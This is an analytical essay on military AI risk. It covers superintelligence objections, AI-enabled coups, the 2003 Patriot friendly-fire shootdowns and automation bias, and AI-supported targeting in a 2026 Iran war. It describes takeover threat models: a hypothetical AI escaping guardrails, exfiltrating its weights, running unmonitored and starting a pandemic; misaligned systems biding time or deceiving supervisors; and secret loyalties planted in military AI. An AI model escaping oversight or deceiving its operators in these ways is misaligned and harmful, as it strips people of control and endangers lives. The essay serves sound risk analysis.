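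One commenter expected armed forces to insist on safeguards, and found GPT-4 more frightening than robot dogs with guns because a private company might release a superintelligence by accident. Pfeifer accepted that armed forces take more precautions than most organisations, but pointed out that better planning would have avoided many defeats. Armed forces are also likely to become less cautious when they think a rival is getting ahead.

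*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, an essay also posted on LessWrong, drew a reply predicting that a treaty on such weapons would do little about the most capable AI systems. The commenter also feared that campaigning for one would use up the goodwill that countries and companies have for global rules on AI. That is a reason to hesitate before pursuing a treaty, but it doesn't apply to a single government deciding whether to connect a frontier model to its own weapons, since declining to do so uses up no goodwill.

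### The case that superintelligence needs no weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take the objection furthest in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They compare humanity fighting such a system to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The regiment could not have been saved by keeping its sabres and muskets from that army.

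People who raise this objection argue that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered yet. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the board game Go as an example of how fast AI can pass human ability. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best.

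*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, outlines the story they use to make the threat concrete. In this outline, no armed force gives the AI system, called Sable, a weapon. Sable gets round its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves.

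Sable, however, starts the pandemic before it becomes a true superintelligence, and to do so it needs laboratories that people have failed to secure. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that a new superintelligence would probably need human cooperation at first. It might get that cooperation by persuasion. In an experiment that Yudkowsky ran in 2002, a person playing an AI had two hours to talk a human guard into letting it out of a box, with nothing of value to offer. At least two guards agreed to let it out.

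So even in the story meant to show that weapons are unnecessary, there is a stage when people could stop the AI system by denying it something it needs. This supports limiting access to lethal tools in general more than it supports a campaign about weapons alone, which would have left Sable's route through the laboratories open.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Tighter security at AI companies and laboratories would make each of Sable's steps harder, and cheap AI models could monitor its messages for signs of a plot. By the time a superintelligence exists, billions of other capable AI agents might be around to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side.

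Kraus also finds it implausible that the developers of such a capable system would face no AI regulation and do no real safety testing. At the start of the story, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically.

### A threshold model

An AI system's ability to resist its operators depends partly on what it controls, but the dilemma treats this ability as a fixed property of the system. Keeping control of a weapon can take much less skill than getting it, so operators might be unable to stop a system that commands 10,000 armed drones, even though it could never have acquired the drones by itself.

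Consider a simple model, with invented numbers, in which every AI system has a capability score. A misaligned system needs a score of 100 to cause a catastrophe if nobody has given it weapons, but only 70 if somebody has.

| Capability | Without weapons | With weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | People stop it | People stop it |
| 85 | People stop it | Catastrophe |
| 110 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

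The dilemma holds for systems that score 60 or 110, but it does not account for those that score 85. Access to weapons is decisive for every system that scores from 70 up to 100.

How much this matters depends on how long the strongest systems in use stay in that range. They take six years to cross it if capability rises by 5 points a year, and six months if it rises by 60. Suppose also that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the strongest system turns against its operators. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, over six years, and about 1 per cent over six months. Withholding weapons would prevent a catastrophe in those cases, but would make no difference once systems pass 100.

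Yudkowsky and Soares expect an abrupt change from AI systems weak enough to study safely to the first ones powerful enough to be a point of no return, and they doubt that safety methods tested on the weaker systems will work on the stronger ones. Kraus complains that they never make clear why the change should be so abrupt. Their reason may be that machine intelligence could leap ahead past some threshold, as human intelligence did when our ancestors' brains grew several times larger than a chimpanzee's, though nobody knows whether it will. The length of the transition may matter a lot. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* guessed that three years of near-human AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about a third as likely.

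The thresholds can also move. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more intelligent than people could still win if there were enough of them and they worked together. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought, estimate how many there might be:

- By 2030, the largest AI company may have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second.
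- Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- If AI systems used computing power as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) of them.

If numbers on that scale lowered the threshold without weapons from 100 to 80, the range in which access matters would shrink from 30 points to 10.

Automating armed forces also makes it easier for AI systems that nobody has armed to use weapons. Pfeifer points out that the more intelligent the military hardware a rogue AI breaks into, the more damage it can do. An AI that breaks into the computers of an ordinary tank battalion still needs crews to drive and fire the tanks, while one that breaks into the control system of an autonomous drone fleet may not need any people. The claim that a capable AI system could simply take weapons therefore becomes more plausible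 as armed forces build weapons that software can operate. This is a reason to limit such weapons, even for someone who expects AI systems to steal weapons they aren't given.

The model's weakest point is its assumption that a misaligned system acts as soon as it can. A more patient system with a score of 85 and no weapons might behave well until it reached 100, or until a successor with the same aims did. Withholding weapons would then only delay the catastrophe, but the delay would still be useful because developers might retrain or replace the system in the meantime, or discover its plans. Software errors and hijackings don't involve a system waiting until it is more capable, so withholding weapons prevents the damage from those altogether.

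### Disasters short of extinction

The dilemma is only about whether humanity survives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a broader standard, under which several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order would count as a catastrophe. A nuclear launch that left survivors would easily meet this standard. So would a drone swarm large enough to kill millions, if anyone could build one.

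In any of these disasters, operators might eventually stop the AI system, either after ten seconds or after it has destroyed several cities. The dilemma treats these outcomes as the same, but anyone who cares about the difference has a reason to keep weapons from AI systems, whatever they think about superintelligence.

Some people give extinction far more weight than any other disaster, because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. Even they have reason to worry about smaller disasters, because governments fighting or recovering from a war would probably be less careful about developing powerful AI and less able to agree on common rules for it.

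### The soldiers who would not storm the parliament

Weapons that obey perfectly create a different danger, because the people who command them may use them to seize power. Today, leaders who want to do this need soldiers, who can refuse.

On 19 August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service, declared a state of emergency. They had confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic within the Soviet Union, went to the Russian parliament building and denounced the takeover. Thousands of people gathered to protect the building, and some tank crews joined them.

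The plotters had more than enough force to take it. They prepared an assault for the night of 20 August, in which Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, was to play a leading role. But Alpha's officers expected a massacre and declined to go in, commanders of other units also held back, and the assault never happened. Three civilians died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass. The next day the troops began to leave Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

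Participants later disagreed about whether anyone had given a final order to attack. The officers probably had different motives. Some did not want to kill civilians, while others may have feared prosecution or doubted that the plotters would win. The refusals still worked, because the plotters needed several units to act together and could not count on any of them.

Soldiers don't always refuse to fire on civilians. In June 1989, Chinese troops fired on crowds in Beijing, although one general had declined to lead his army into the city. *Liberty by Design*, an essay on AI and political power, is too optimistic in stating that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. But a leader can rarely be sure in advance which units will obey, and this uncertainty discourages many coups.

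Autonomous weapons could remove much of the uncertainty in planning a coup. A plotter can't ask a regiment how it would respond to an illegal order without risking a leak. With access to the software that controls a robot force, the plotter could test a copy in thousands of simulated coups and act only if it always obeyed. Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a coup becomes much less risky for anyone who can reliably assess which AI systems would support it.

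### How AI could enable a coup

Davidson and colleagues consider AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identify three developments that would make a coup easier.

AI systems could replace soldiers and officials and be openly loyal to one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a head of state pushes for robot soldiers to obey him as commander-in-chief as tensions with a rival rise. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never decide which takes priority, so in some situations the robots obey illegal orders.

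AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which would then pass it on to its successors. Years later, an armed force could buy robots that pass every test but still obey someone outside the chain of command.

A few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to hack into an existing robot force or to design and build a new one in secret. Raising a private army now takes so many people that someone would almost certainly report it, but a fully automated factory has no employees to report it.

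A plotter would not need to control the whole army. The report cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small groups like these succeed when other forces don't intervene, and a plotter might use hacking to prevent them from intervening.

The report matches each military route to a coup with a safeguard:

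| Route to a coup | Main safeguard |
|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Spread control so that nobody commands enough weapons for a coup |
| Military AI with secret loyalties | Use AI from several independent developers, and audit it |
| Hacking of military AI | Use the strongest hacking tools to find and repair weaknesses before sharing them widely |
| Secret construction of a robot force | Require government oversight of AI weapons research and of factories that could make weapons |

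If several contractors all use the same AI model to design their weapons, that model could put the same hidden loyalty into each design, so buying from several contractors is not enough. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the AI models to come from independent developers. They also suggest an emergency off switch that does not depend on a neural network behaving as intended. More tentatively, they propose a rule that fully autonomous weapons may never fire on a country's own citizens.

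### Objections to the analysis

The scenarios require AI systems and robots that can fully replace human soldiers, which no country has. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on much more advanced AI than existed at the time. They argue for early safeguards because capabilities could arrive quickly and rules take time to design. This argument is reasonable for rules about who commands autonomous weapons, which impose little burden before such weapons are common. It is less persuasive for restrictions that would slow useful research now.

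A leader determined to seize power might also remove the safeguards first. The report accepts this but argues that a government can't change a contract's terms on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would try only if an easy chance came along. This resembles Zimring's finding about guns, since removing the means works best on people without a settled plan. But a president who had already captured the courts and the legislature would be much harder to stop.

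A more serious difficulty with the proposal to train military AI systems to refuse illegal orders is that they could also refuse a legitimate commander, by mistake or because they are misaligned. Plotters usually claim that the law is on their side, and with help from a capable AI adviser they might find a loophole that the software would accept but an officer never would. Davidson and colleagues recognise that armed forces may be reluctant to trust AI systems with such judgments, and they do not settle how a system should behave when authorities disagree about what is legal.

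Their proposal to divide command among people avoids most of this difficulty. Junior officers would each control a small group of weapons, so a general could use a large force only by persuading many subordinates, as the plotters had to in Moscow. Alternatively, several senior people would have to approve the orders for a large force. Both arrangements slow down decisions, which is a disadvantage in war, but they let people keep the power to refuse and don't require solving the problem of machine judgment first.

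A coup by people could also lead to a takeover by AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotter has to trust AI systems with force and can't easily use other people to keep them under control. Davidson and colleagues likewise expect that a coup using deceptively misaligned systems might succeed only until those systems seized power. A misaligned system too weak to acquire weapons by itself could get them from an ambitious person who believed it was loyal.

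## The Patriot missile system in 2003, a weapon with human supervisors

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its operators could stop it from firing, yet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The case is a good test of human supervision, which armed forces usually cite in response to worries about automated weapons. British and American investigators later published a good deal about what the crews had seen and done.

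### How Patriot works

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), the Army activated its first Patriot battalion in 1982 and originally wanted the system to counter fast aircraft. Later upgrades let it attack short-range ballistic missiles as well. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew.

The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one, largely by how it flies. The battery can also send a radio challenge called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", which equipment on a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The crew sees the computer's classification as a symbol on a screen.

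Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot (a human "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (a human "on the loop"). The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There is little friendly traffic at that height, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a lot of risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not handle every step of intercepting one in time.

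Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated how long the steps take:

1. Radar and other sensors detect a launch (20 seconds).
2. The officer in charge checks the track, the predicted point of impact and the IFF response, with help from an assistant (10 to 60 seconds).
3. The crew selects a launcher, and the system loads target data into the missile (20 seconds).

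The whole sequence takes 50 to 100 seconds. One type of Iraqi missile reached its target in three to four minutes and another in six to seven, so a crew had little time to spare. Humans exercise judgment mainly in the second step, which lasts a minute at most.

### Three incidents in two weeks

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, heading straight towards them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no answer and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the jet's pilot and navigator.

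The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which gave the crew about a minute to decide. The inquiry board identified a long chain of contributing causes, including these:

- The computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.
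- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a failed power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
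- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training did not focus on spotting false alarms.

The board found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the American investigation blamed the failed IFF and found no negligence. But Aviation Week's *Tornado shoot-down lesson* reported that the American investigators also warned that operators "must never allow themselves to become overly reliant" on their machines.

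On 24 March, a Patriot radar south of the Iraqi city of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM, an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If this unconfirmed claim is true, nobody was supervising the battery.

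By then commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had crews put the launchers on standby, so a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. There are two accounts of how this happened.

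In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the aircraft for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then made it too. Each report made the others involved more confident that the aircraft was a missile, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

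The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both of them an added check failed. In Hawley's version, the second look itself triggered the launch. In Central Command's version, three groups agreed on a wrong answer, possibly because their radars and software shared a weakness.

### What the investigators blamed, and what changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

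The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

The panel attributed the attacks on friendly aircraft to poor identification friend or foe (IFF), poor data sharing between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that did not suit the war. The encrypted IFF had already performed badly in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

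The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 almost everything in the sky was friendly. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of war, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly flights, even a low error rate could make a large share of engagements wrong. Patriot units wrongly shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but these two errors made up 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. If they had fired at one sortie in 1,000, they would have made 41 wrong engagements and nine right ones.

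Hawley credits the Army with adding more oversight of decisions to fire, teaching trainees how to question the computer's classifications, and including incidents like those of 2003 in training. But as of 2017, the Army had not made training substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

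### Why supervisors stop checking

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or they act on a false warning. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the second kind of mistake, although "bias" may be unfair to them, since they did what the Army had taught them to do.

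Supervision is also difficult in itself. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They also lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent months watching the computer work may be slow to notice a problem and slower to take over. Simulators help, but crews have difficulty rehearsing the extreme situations in which they most need to intervene.

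Supervisors can become worse at catching a system's errors as it becomes more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people accept more wrong advice from a machine that is consistently very accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes one wrong classification in 1,000 and its supervisor catches nine out of ten of these errors, so that one classification in 10,000 is an error that gets through. If engineers then cut the error rate to one in 5,000, but the supervisor becomes complacent and catches only half of the errors, the same number still get through.

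Patriot's record did not justify the trust that its crews placed in it. The Army was delighted with the system after the 1991 war, and Hawley thinks this led to complacency. But a congressional investigator told CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported only two to four successful interceptions in 44 attempts. Many interceptors had exploded in the sky without hitting anything, which looked like success from the ground. In exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, Patriot crews using simulated missiles "shot down" friendly aircraft, once including a whole formation of four F-16s.

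Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

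After each answer, most participants received a suggestion, which was randomly right or wrong, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the suggestion came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Among participants who received AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that greater knowledge makes them careful.

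The differences are modest, and counting changed answers is a rough way to measure bias because it includes people who accepted good advice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

Kahn and colleagues addressed some of these problems in May 2025 by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice when they could have seen the right one. The public did so in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets less than half as often (Defense One, 2026). Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI system as for one still in testing, while the comparison group treated the two almost alike.

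This is encouraging, and the researchers suggest that military education may be part of the reason. But the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in practice against 52 per cent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether the cadets did better because they used AI more wisely or because they were more skilled at the task. The cadets also didn't believe that a missile was coming towards them.

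Supervisors can also reject a machine's advice when it is good, which is called algorithm aversion. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found strong evidence of this in military decision-making. The effect was strongest when an attack threatened a lot of collateral damage. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

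These findings are compatible with what happened to the Tornado. Someone deciding whether to bomb a building may worry most about killing civilians, and so distrust a machine that recommends bombing it, while a crew that believes a missile is seconds away may worry most about hesitating. If this is right, human supervisors are least likely to question a machine when it reports an attack, which is also when a mistaken response could start a wider conflict.

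### The case for automatic mode

Despite his criticism, Hawley supports highly automated air defence in some situations, where trusting the system too little is as dangerous as trusting it too much. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, operators who insist on approving each interception may be overwhelmed, and people on the ground will die.

The two possible errors also differ in severity. Bertuccelli estimates that failing to stop a missile could kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would usually kill fewer than ten. If a missile would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken launch would kill two, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a real, stoppable missile is above about 1 in 500. By that rule, a crew would be justified in firing at many targets that turn out to be false alarms.

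This is a strong defence of automatic fire against missiles aimed at cities. It applies less well to the Tornado, because the Patriot crew mistook the aircraft for a missile aimed at their own battery. If four soldiers were in danger and a mistake would kill two airmen, the chance of a real missile would have to be above one in three for firing to save lives on average. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that it has a single automatic mode with few points at which operators can influence it. This makes it difficult to apply such different standards in the same war.

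People also shoot down friendly aircraft when no automated battery is involved. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces downed three American F-15Es, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. All seven airmen survived. We can't tell from these cases whether pilots or Patriot batteries make fewer mistakes, because we don't know how many chances for error there were in each war.

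CSIS's *Patriot* describes the system as the US Army's main air and missile defence system and says 18 countries operate it. Ukraine has used it against Russian aircraft and ballistic missiles since 2023, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran have made Congress worry whether there are enough interceptors. Its record with friendly aircraft since 2003 is harder to establish. In August 2024, Ukraine investigated whether a Patriot had shot down one of its own F-16s.

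### From written rules to learned ones

In 2003, Patriot classified objects using rules that engineers had written. The British board could compare the Tornado's descent with those rules, find them too broad and recommend tighter ones. A neural network has no written rules to check in this way, so it would be harder to know whether a correction had worked.

A learning system trained on thousands of recorded flights might also have avoided the mistake, because it might distinguish a descending jet from a missile better than any written rule. But it would have far fewer recordings of missile attacks to learn from, and an enemy can change how its missiles fly. Hawley calls software "brittle" when it cannot cope with unusual situations, and training on past data does not remove that weakness.

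A learning system could be easier or harder to supervise. The study that Schneier quotes found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the machine's advice more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. A Patriot crew also has at most a minute to read an explanation. Hawley wants crews to learn through experience when to trust a system, but if developers retrain it every few months, some of that experience will be out of date.

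The Patriot crews in 2003 had trouble catching the mistakes of a computer that had no aims of its own and so was not trying to deceive them. CBS News reported that the computer usually corrected its false tracks without help. A misaligned system that understood its supervisors could present a false threat when they were least able to check it. The events of 2003 did not test whether people can supervise such a system.

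## Human approval of AI-assisted strikes in the 2026 Iran war

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire, but commanders who plan to bomb a building often have days or weeks and can ask analysts and lawyers to check the target first. If human approval can make military AI safe anywhere, it should work for these planned strikes. Many defenders of military AI rely on human approval, arguing that a decision-support system only proposes targets, so a bad proposal does no harm unless a person agrees to it.

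The United States and Israel used this arrangement when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, which provides decision support. By the end of the first month, the total was 13,000. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot. American missiles hit an elementary school on the first day.

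### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The data-analysis company Palantir makes Maven. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and funding. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary critical of the system, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries a Washington Post investigation, and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe roughly this sequence:

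1. Maven collects data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports.
2. Language models, including Claude from the AI company Anthropic, scan the relevant documents and summarise them.
3. Maven suggests targets, gives coordinates for each and ranks them by importance.
4. Military staff use it to plan the strike, down to the fuel and munitions.
5. Legal advisers review the target and a commander approves it, usually a three-star general or admiral.
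6. AI tools help to assess the result afterwards.

People also do a lot of work before Maven suggests anything. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally recheck the entry for a fixed site, like a military base, in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures.

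Target vetting is a separate check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, this check is optional. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command vetted its targets.

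Human approval of each strike therefore involves a chain of people, most of whom rely on someone else's work. The commander sees a target that an analyst has entered, software has ranked and a lawyer has cleared. All three steps may rely on the same old database entry, in which case they are not independent checks on the target.

### The school in Minab

The school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, occupied a building that had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes satellite images showing that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school had its own website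 and appeared on Google Maps. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command.

An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, so the people planning the strike never saw the note. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that analysts looked at the building several times, but nobody updated the entry.

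Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school about an hour after the bombing of Iran began, as parents were arriving to take their children home. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, puts it at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that there was still no complete list of victims or firm count of the munitions that hit the building.

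The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. The public's information comes mainly from leaks, journalists and a United Nations inquiry. In March, people briefed on a preliminary military inquiry said the United States was at fault and had probably used outdated data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that analysts could not update all the records before the attack began.

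The claim about AI comes from officials involved in the unreleased review, who spoke to Bloomberg. In Torpey's summary of their account, the failures were bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

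Palantir says that there is no evidence its software was at fault and that it is not responsible for the underlying data. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that search for signs that a target is invalid, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. So an automatic check was evidently possible, but this doesn't show that Palantir had promised one.

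Accounts of what Claude did conflict. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti says it summarised documents. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

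This evidence doesn't show that AI caused the deaths. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the site was probably on a list already, with or without Maven. The case against relying on human approval holds even if AI wasn't the cause, because people were responsible for every stage of the process and approved a target that an internet search could have ruled out.

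### How long it takes to check a thousand targets

O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review each target. Earlier Israeli software drew similar complaints. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was male, although they knew that about one name in ten was wrong. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

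A hypothetical calculation shows how far the number of targets forces people to hurry. Suppose that a force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours:

- A day has 86,400 seconds, so the force strikes one target every 86 seconds.
- If each target gets 20 minutes of review, the total is 20,000 minutes of work.
- A day has 1,440 minutes, so the work needs about 14 reviewers at any one time, or 42 people in three shifts.
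- Two hours of review for each target would need about 84 reviewers at a time, or roughly 250 people.

These are small numbers for a military that can bomb 1,000 places in a day. The Pentagon used to employ more people for related work, hiring about 166 to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). According to Torpey, those teams later shrank by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

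Haste was therefore partly a choice, but the solution is harder than the calculation makes it look. Good reviewers are scarce. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's original Project Maven, says that targeting had declined as a career and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. Reviewers can work at the same time, but a single commander who insisted on personally examining all 1,000 targets would have less than 86 seconds for each. A mobile missile launcher may also drive away during a 20-minute review and then fire a missile that could kill people.

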